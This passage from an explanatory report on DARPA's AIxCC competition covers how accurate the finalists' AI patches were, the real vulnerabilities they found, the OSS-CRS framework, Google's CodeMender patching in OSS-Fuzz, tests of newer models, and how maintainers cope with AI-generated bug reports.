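| Fuzzing Brain | 60 | 14 | 23.3% |

Shellphish fuzzed each patched program for five minutes before submitting the patch, which probably helped its accuracy, but it also submitted few patches and may have had easier flaws to fix. Most of Theori's and Fuzzing Brain's invalid patches came in bursts on one or two challenges. The researchers suspect these systems generated patches in parallel without removing duplicates. The rules counted surplus patches for the same flaw as inaccurate, so some of the patches that lowered a team's accuracy may have been good fixes.

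A separate experiment gives a better idea of how often a plausible patch is wrong. Zhang and colleagues gave two AI agents a working PoV for each of the 63 flaws and asked them for patches. The agents were Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, and MultiRetrieval, a simple patching agent from Team Atlanta's system. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025. Two reviewers then examined every patch that compiled, stopped the crash and passed the project's tests.

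Claude Code's patches for 53 flaws passed these automatic checks, but the reviewers rejected 20 of them (38%). They also rejected 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57 (46%). The researchers call the rejected patches semantically incorrect, meaning that they leave the cause of the flaw in place or change what the program is supposed to do.

One patch for the image library libavif stopped the crash but produced wrong colours at the edges of pictures. Another, for the Linux system software systemd, removed a line that releases memory, so the program would use more and more memory over time. When a flaw made a program loop forever, the agents often limited the number of repetitions without fixing the faulty logic.

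Such mistakes take a lot of work to catch. The two agents cost about $340 to run, while the manual review took two person-weeks. The competitors correctly patched 16 flaws that neither agent had fixed. Between them, the agents fixed nine that no competitor had, probably because the competitors had to find the flaws first and were working on many challenges at once.

Bad patches also caused most of the mistakes in bundles. The teams got 91 of 99 bundles right. Of the eight wrong ones, seven had a patch that did not work and one matched the wrong items.

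### The real flaws

The systems also found zero-days, real flaws that the organizers had not planted and that were previously unknown to the project's maintainers. Eight challenges contained no synthetic vulnerabilities at all and served only as places to look for these. Every team found at least one, but the published totals differ:

| Source | Real flaws | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA, August 2025 | 18 | 6 in C and 12 in Java, with 11 patches |
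| Zhang and colleagues | 25 | Distinct flaws in 10 projects, 12 of them patched |
| Woeste | 27 | Candidate issues that outside engineers reproduced |

DARPA announced its total on the day of the results, before the analysis was finished. Zhang and colleagues later worked from the full competition database and counted 10 flaws in C and 15 in Java. Woeste writes for the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), which handled the reports to maintainers and had the security company Ada Logics check each issue first. Nobody has published a list that matches the 27 issues to the 25 flaws. The counts most likely differ because the two groups disagreed on which crashes to treat as the same flaw.

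Zhang and colleagues withheld the technical details because some of the flaws were still unpatched, so little is known about what kinds they were. More than half were in PDFBox (nine) or Apache POI (four).

Not all of these bugs were security problems. Under Apache POI's security policy, users should expect any type of exception, Java's term for a run-time error, when the library processes a document. An input that merely causes an exception is therefore not a vulnerability by the project's standards, though it counted as one in the competition. Woeste suggests that future systems check a project's documentation for such exclusions before they report anything.

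The maintainers already knew about some of the remaining flaws. OSS-Fuzz had found one, which the project had not yet fixed, and maintainers had fixed others before Ada Logics finished its checks. Woeste thinks this happened because people from the competition had already given the projects their new harnesses, and fuzzing with those harnesses found the same bugs again.

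## What reached open-source projects after the competition

In its 2024 post about the trial system, Google promised to integrate advances from the competition into OSS-Fuzz as they emerged, so that they would directly benefit open-source security. There are two obvious places to look for such benefits. OSS-CRS, a framework built mainly by members of Team Atlanta, runs the finalists' systems on projects in the OSS-Fuzz format. Since July 2026, OSS-Fuzz itself has used CodeMender, an AI agent from Google DeepMind, to propose patches for some of the bugs it finds.

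### Why the released systems were hard to reuse

All seven finalists released their code, but few outsiders could run it. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the seven codebases and found that every system targeted the competition's Azure environment, which no longer exists. Atlantis, Team Atlanta's winning system, needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 tebibytes of cloud storage, and it called Azure services to add machines as it ran.

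The systems' components were also hard to separate. A researcher who wanted to combine Atlantis's fuzzers with the patcher from Buttercup, Trail of Bits' system, would have had to rewrite one to work inside the other system. Each team had built its own tools for tracking model spending, rebuilding projects and testing patches, and would have to keep them working as cloud services and models changed.

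Four teams later published a standalone version of their system or instructions for running it locally. However, Andrew Chin's slides *OSS-CRS*, from a talk in May 2026, list only two of the seven systems as active, with two archived and three showing no activity.

### How OSS-CRS runs them

OSS-CRS does not find bugs itself. It gives other systems a common way to run on an ordinary computer, in three steps:

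1. **Prepare** builds the CRS's own tools. They contain nothing about the target, so the user can reuse them on other projects.
2. **Build** compiles the target project with whatever sanitizers and measurements the CRS needs, starting from the project's OSS-Fuzz files.
3. **Run** starts one or more CRSs on the project, each with its own processor cores, memory and model budget.

Suppose someone runs a fuzzer and a patching agent together on the picture parser from the first section. The fuzzer finds a file with a 20-byte title that overflows the 16-byte buffer and saves it in a folder for finished results. OSS-CRS copies the file to a shared folder, where the patching agent picks it up and writes a fix. OSS-CRS applies the fix to a saved, compiled copy of the parser, recompiles what changed, runs the parser on the file again and then runs the project's tests. The fuzzer and the agent never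 communicate directly, so one can crash without stopping the other.

All requests to language models go through a single program that adds up the cost. Once a CRS has spent its budget, the program rejects any further requests from it. Without such a cap, a single CRS can spend more than $1,000 an hour, according to Chin and colleagues.

The team ported Atlantis's three bug-finding parts to OSS-CRS in only about one, three and just over four person-days. They left out a component that computes inputs by solving the program's conditions mathematically, but it had contributed only 1.7% of Atlantis's results in the competition.

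OSS-CRS still requires a project to have a build script and at least one harness, a restriction that also shaped the final. A June proposal in OpenSSF's *Meeting Notes* (2026) would relax this restriction by having an AI agent write new harnesses for an OSS-Fuzz project and pass them to a bug-finding CRS.

### What the trial found

Chin and colleagues tested the ported Atlantis on eight OSS-Fuzz projects, ranging from about 3,000 to nearly two million lines of code. Some had only recently joined OSS-Fuzz, and others had been heavily fuzzed for years. Each project got 16 processor cores and 64 gigabytes of memory for up to 24 hours, and at most $50 for language models.

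The team has published different totals for what it found:

| Source | Bugs | Projects | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint, March 2026 | 10, three of high severity | 8 | 3 fixed, 1 confirmed, 6 awaiting a reply |
| OpenSSF, April 2026 | 25 | 16 | 9 fixed, 8 confirmed with fixes in progress |
| Workshop version, August 2026 | 7, one of high severity | 6 | Not given |

*From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) gives the figure of 25, and Woeste gives the status of those bugs. The figure includes every bug Team Atlanta had found with OSS-CRS by then, including those in PHP and the caching program memcached, so it is broader than the trial's count.

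The drop from 10 to 7 is harder to explain. Chin and colleagues presented the lower figure at WOOT, a workshop on offensive security, and their abstract gives no reason for the change. Six of the original ten reports were still unanswered in March, so maintainers may have since rejected some or judged them less serious. The 17 bugs that maintainers have fixed or confirmed are the firmest evidence that the system is useful outside the competition.

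It is less clear how much of this is due to AI, because the preprint does not compare Atlantis with an ordinary fuzzer on the same eight projects. It also does not settle whether several CRSs sharing their findings do better than one working alone.

### Whether Google has adopted any of the systems

Taesoo Kim said in his interview with OpenSSF that his team wanted to work with Google's to make such systems part of mainstream OSS-Fuzz, so that anyone could plug in a CRS and evaluate it. OSS-CRS's *RFC*, the project's design proposal, lists this kind of integration among its goals. It explains that integration is hindered because OSS-Fuzz offers a fixed choice of fuzzers and has no way to limit what an AI system spends on models.

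There is no public evidence that Google has merged any finalist's system into OSS-Fuzz or run one there. The design proposal describes OSS-CRS as an independent framework, and the April roadmap in OpenSSF's *Meeting Notes* (2026) has no step for running it inside OSS-Fuzz. By then the developers had integrated bug-finding systems from all the finalists, and they next planned to run these systems themselves on a selection of open-source projects.

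Software that came out of the competition also uses Google's work. OSS-CRS depends on OSS-Fuzz's project files, and OpenSSF's registry of OSS-CRS components includes one that sorts crashes with ClusterFuzz. The registry also has parts of the finalists' systems and wrappers for general coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI.

Those general agents now compete seriously with OSS-CRS. After a bug-finding campaign both inside and outside OSS-CRS, a contributor told OpenSSF's July 2026 meeting that security researchers tend to look for one kind of bug across many projects. A general agent can do this, but OSS-CRS could not carry knowledge from one project to another, choose its own targets or resume an interrupted campaign.

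Other finalists have run their systems on open-source projects without waiting for Google. According to Woeste, Fuzzing Brain has found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects, including the printing system CUPS and the reverse-engineering tool Ghidra. Maintainers have confirmed 43 of them and patched 36. 42-b3yond-6ug has found 12 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and related components and 10 elsewhere.

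Teams earn the $1.4 million in integration prizes from DARPA and ARPA-H by showing that their systems are effective on real projects. Jeff Diecks, who leads OpenSSF's work on AIxCC, explains this in OpenSSF's podcast episode *Cyber Reasoning Systems* (2026).

### CodeMender in OSS-Fuzz

Google added automatic patching to OSS-Fuzz on July 29, 2026. Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, describe what happens after OSS-Fuzz finds a vulnerability:

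1. OSS-Fuzz sends the details of the crash and the relevant source code to CodeMender.
2. CodeMender explores several possible causes in parallel, settles on one and writes a patch.
3. The system tests the patch in an isolated environment. The patch must compile, stop the crash and pass the project's functional tests.
4. A Google engineer reviews the patch.
5. OSS-Fuzz attaches it to the vulnerability report, and the maintainers decide whether to use it.

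Google also checks each project's rules on AI contributions and sends no patches to projects that restrict them. Other eligible projects already in OSS-Fuzz receive patches without signing up, and can opt out in their configuration file. The human review is a temporary measure for the beta phase.

The service covers only memory-safety bugs in C and C++. The picture parser's overflow would qualify, but none of the final's 23 planted Java flaws would. Starting with memory errors is sensible because a sanitizer shows clearly whether one is gone, but this excludes Java, the language in which AI had added most to fuzzing in the final.

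The third step is the same loop that Google recommended to competitors in 2024 and that all seven finalists built. That similarity does not make CodeMender a product of AIxCC. Kilian and Ingram credit Google DeepMind and do not mention the competition. Google's 2024 post pointed competitors to a design for AI patching that Google had already published. Popa and Flynn (2025) announced CodeMender two months after the final and presented it as a successor to Google's own bug-finding work, including OSS-Fuzz. The competition may have influenced the engineers, but Google has not said so.

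Google has added AI patching to OSS-Fuzz, as its 2024 post led people to expect, but there is no documentation that any of it came from the competitors. Google has not published how many patches CodeMender has written, how many its reviewers rejected or how many maintainers accepted. A week before the OSS-Fuzz launch, Google also began offering CodeMender to customers as a managed service (Poireault, 2026, *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent*).

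In the closest published test, *Fixing Security Vulnerabilities with Agentic AI in OSS Fuzz* (2026), Yuntong Zhang and colleagues adapted a different agent to bugs from OSS-Fuzz. They report plausible patches for 61% to 72% of past vulnerabilities and similar results on ones that were still open. Projects merged several of the patches. Plausible patches are not always correct, so these percentages are an upper limit on the share of real fixes.

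### What newer models can do

The 2025 results are already a poor guide to what AI can do. In early 2026, Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* repeated the patching experiment on the final's 63 planted flaws with newer models. The team tested ten combinations of coding agent and model, allowing each up to three attempts per flaw.

The best combinations of model and agent fixed about 45 flaws and the weakest about 36, compared with 33 for Claude Code in the earlier experiment. The choice of model mattered more than the agent. Some of the improvement came within a single model family, with Claude Opus 4.6 doing clearly better than Opus 4.5.

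Semantically incorrect patches remained common, making up about 20% of the patches that passed the automatic checks for the best combinations and about 40% for the weakest. The team's manual review found 145 of them. The most common fault, found in 55, was a change to the program's normal behaviour, and 38 treated the symptom but not the cause. For example, some agents enlarged a buffer without correcting the calculation that overflowed it. In the picture parser, a 64-byte buffer would stop the crash from a 20-byte title, but a 65-byte title would still overflow it.

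Google plans to end its human review. If CodeMender were as accurate as the best of these agents, maintainers would then receive about 20 wrong patches for every 100 that passed the automatic checks. Team Atlanta found that it could reduce the problem by having another AI agent compare patches from several agents and choose one. The chosen patches were usually better than any single agent's, but comparing more than three candidates did not reliably improve the results.

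*Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, 2026) reports worse results from a harder test, in which ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 tried to patch six serious and complex real flaws. A patch succeeded only if it blocked every known way to exploit the flaw and made no erroneous change to the program. Both models had a low success rate. The researchers chose difficult flaws and sometimes gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, so the rate would probably be higher for ordinary OSS-Fuzz bugs. The results are still evidence for keeping skilled reviewers where a flaw can be reached in several ways.

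Newer systems have overtaken the competition's winner, Atlantis, at finding bugs. In *CODE-AUGUR*, Luo, Zafar and colleagues (2026) tested their system on AIxCC challenges and a second set of known bugs. It found between 34% and 370% more bugs than Claude Code and Atlantis, depending on the comparison.

When an AI agent wrongly decides that some code is safe, it moves on and nothing tests that decision. Code-Augur addresses this by making the agent write down the assumption behind each decision that code is safe, as a check in the program. A fuzzer then looks for inputs that make the check fail.

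In one AIxCC challenge, based on the colour-management library Little CMS, an agent could easily conclude that two descriptions of a picture always have the same number of colour channels. A special setting bypasses the code that enforces this, so one description can have 13 channels and the other only one, and the program later reads past a 4-byte buffer. With a check that the two numbers match, the fuzzer only has to make them differ, which is easier than triggering the bad read. Code-Augur also found 22 new vulnerabilities in real projects, and developers have fixed or confirmed 16 of them.

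### What maintainers have to deal with

As AI gets better at finding bugs, maintainers have more reports to check. Chin and colleagues cite two complaints that call for different remedies. The curl project ended its bug bounty, which paid people for reporting flaws, after AI-written submissions overwhelmed its reviewers with unconfirmed findings. FFmpeg's maintainers, who develop widely used video software, accused Google of producing "CVE slop" because it reported real bugs without fixing them. (CVE is the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.)

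OSS-Fuzz and the finalists' systems both provide a working PoV, which addresses curl's complaint. A patch addresses FFmpeg's complaint only if it is correct, because otherwise the maintainer also has to review bad code. Chin and colleagues therefore checked every patch by hand before sending it, and OpenSSF provides people to check reports and patches before they reach a project.

Diecks recalls that some projects found it too aggressive when a team introduced itself by submitting an AI-written change directly. OpenSSF's group suggested first opening an issue that explained how the system found the bug, with the patch attached for consideration. CodeMender's patches arrive similarly, attached to a report from a service the project already uses.

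By late 2026 many others were sending maintainers AI-generated findings and trying to limit the burden:

- Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects.
- Athena, a coalition of about two dozen companies, combines duplicate reports and sends them in batches. According to SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026), it had processed over 20,000 findings and developed more than 2,000 patches by June.
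- Anthropic offers a free scanner that sends maintainers reports with proposed fixes, as Gooding (2026), in *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*, reported.

Trail of Bits, the competition's runner-up, has published the most detailed figures on what happens to such reports. In *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), it launched a programme for important open-source projects and promised patches as well as bug reports. By August it had reported 2,036 potential bugs across 70 codebases. Projects had merged fixes for 466 of them, and fixes for another 213 were awaiting a decision. The other 1,357, two-thirds of the total, had no fix submitted or merged, although the total includes some reports closed after an initial check.
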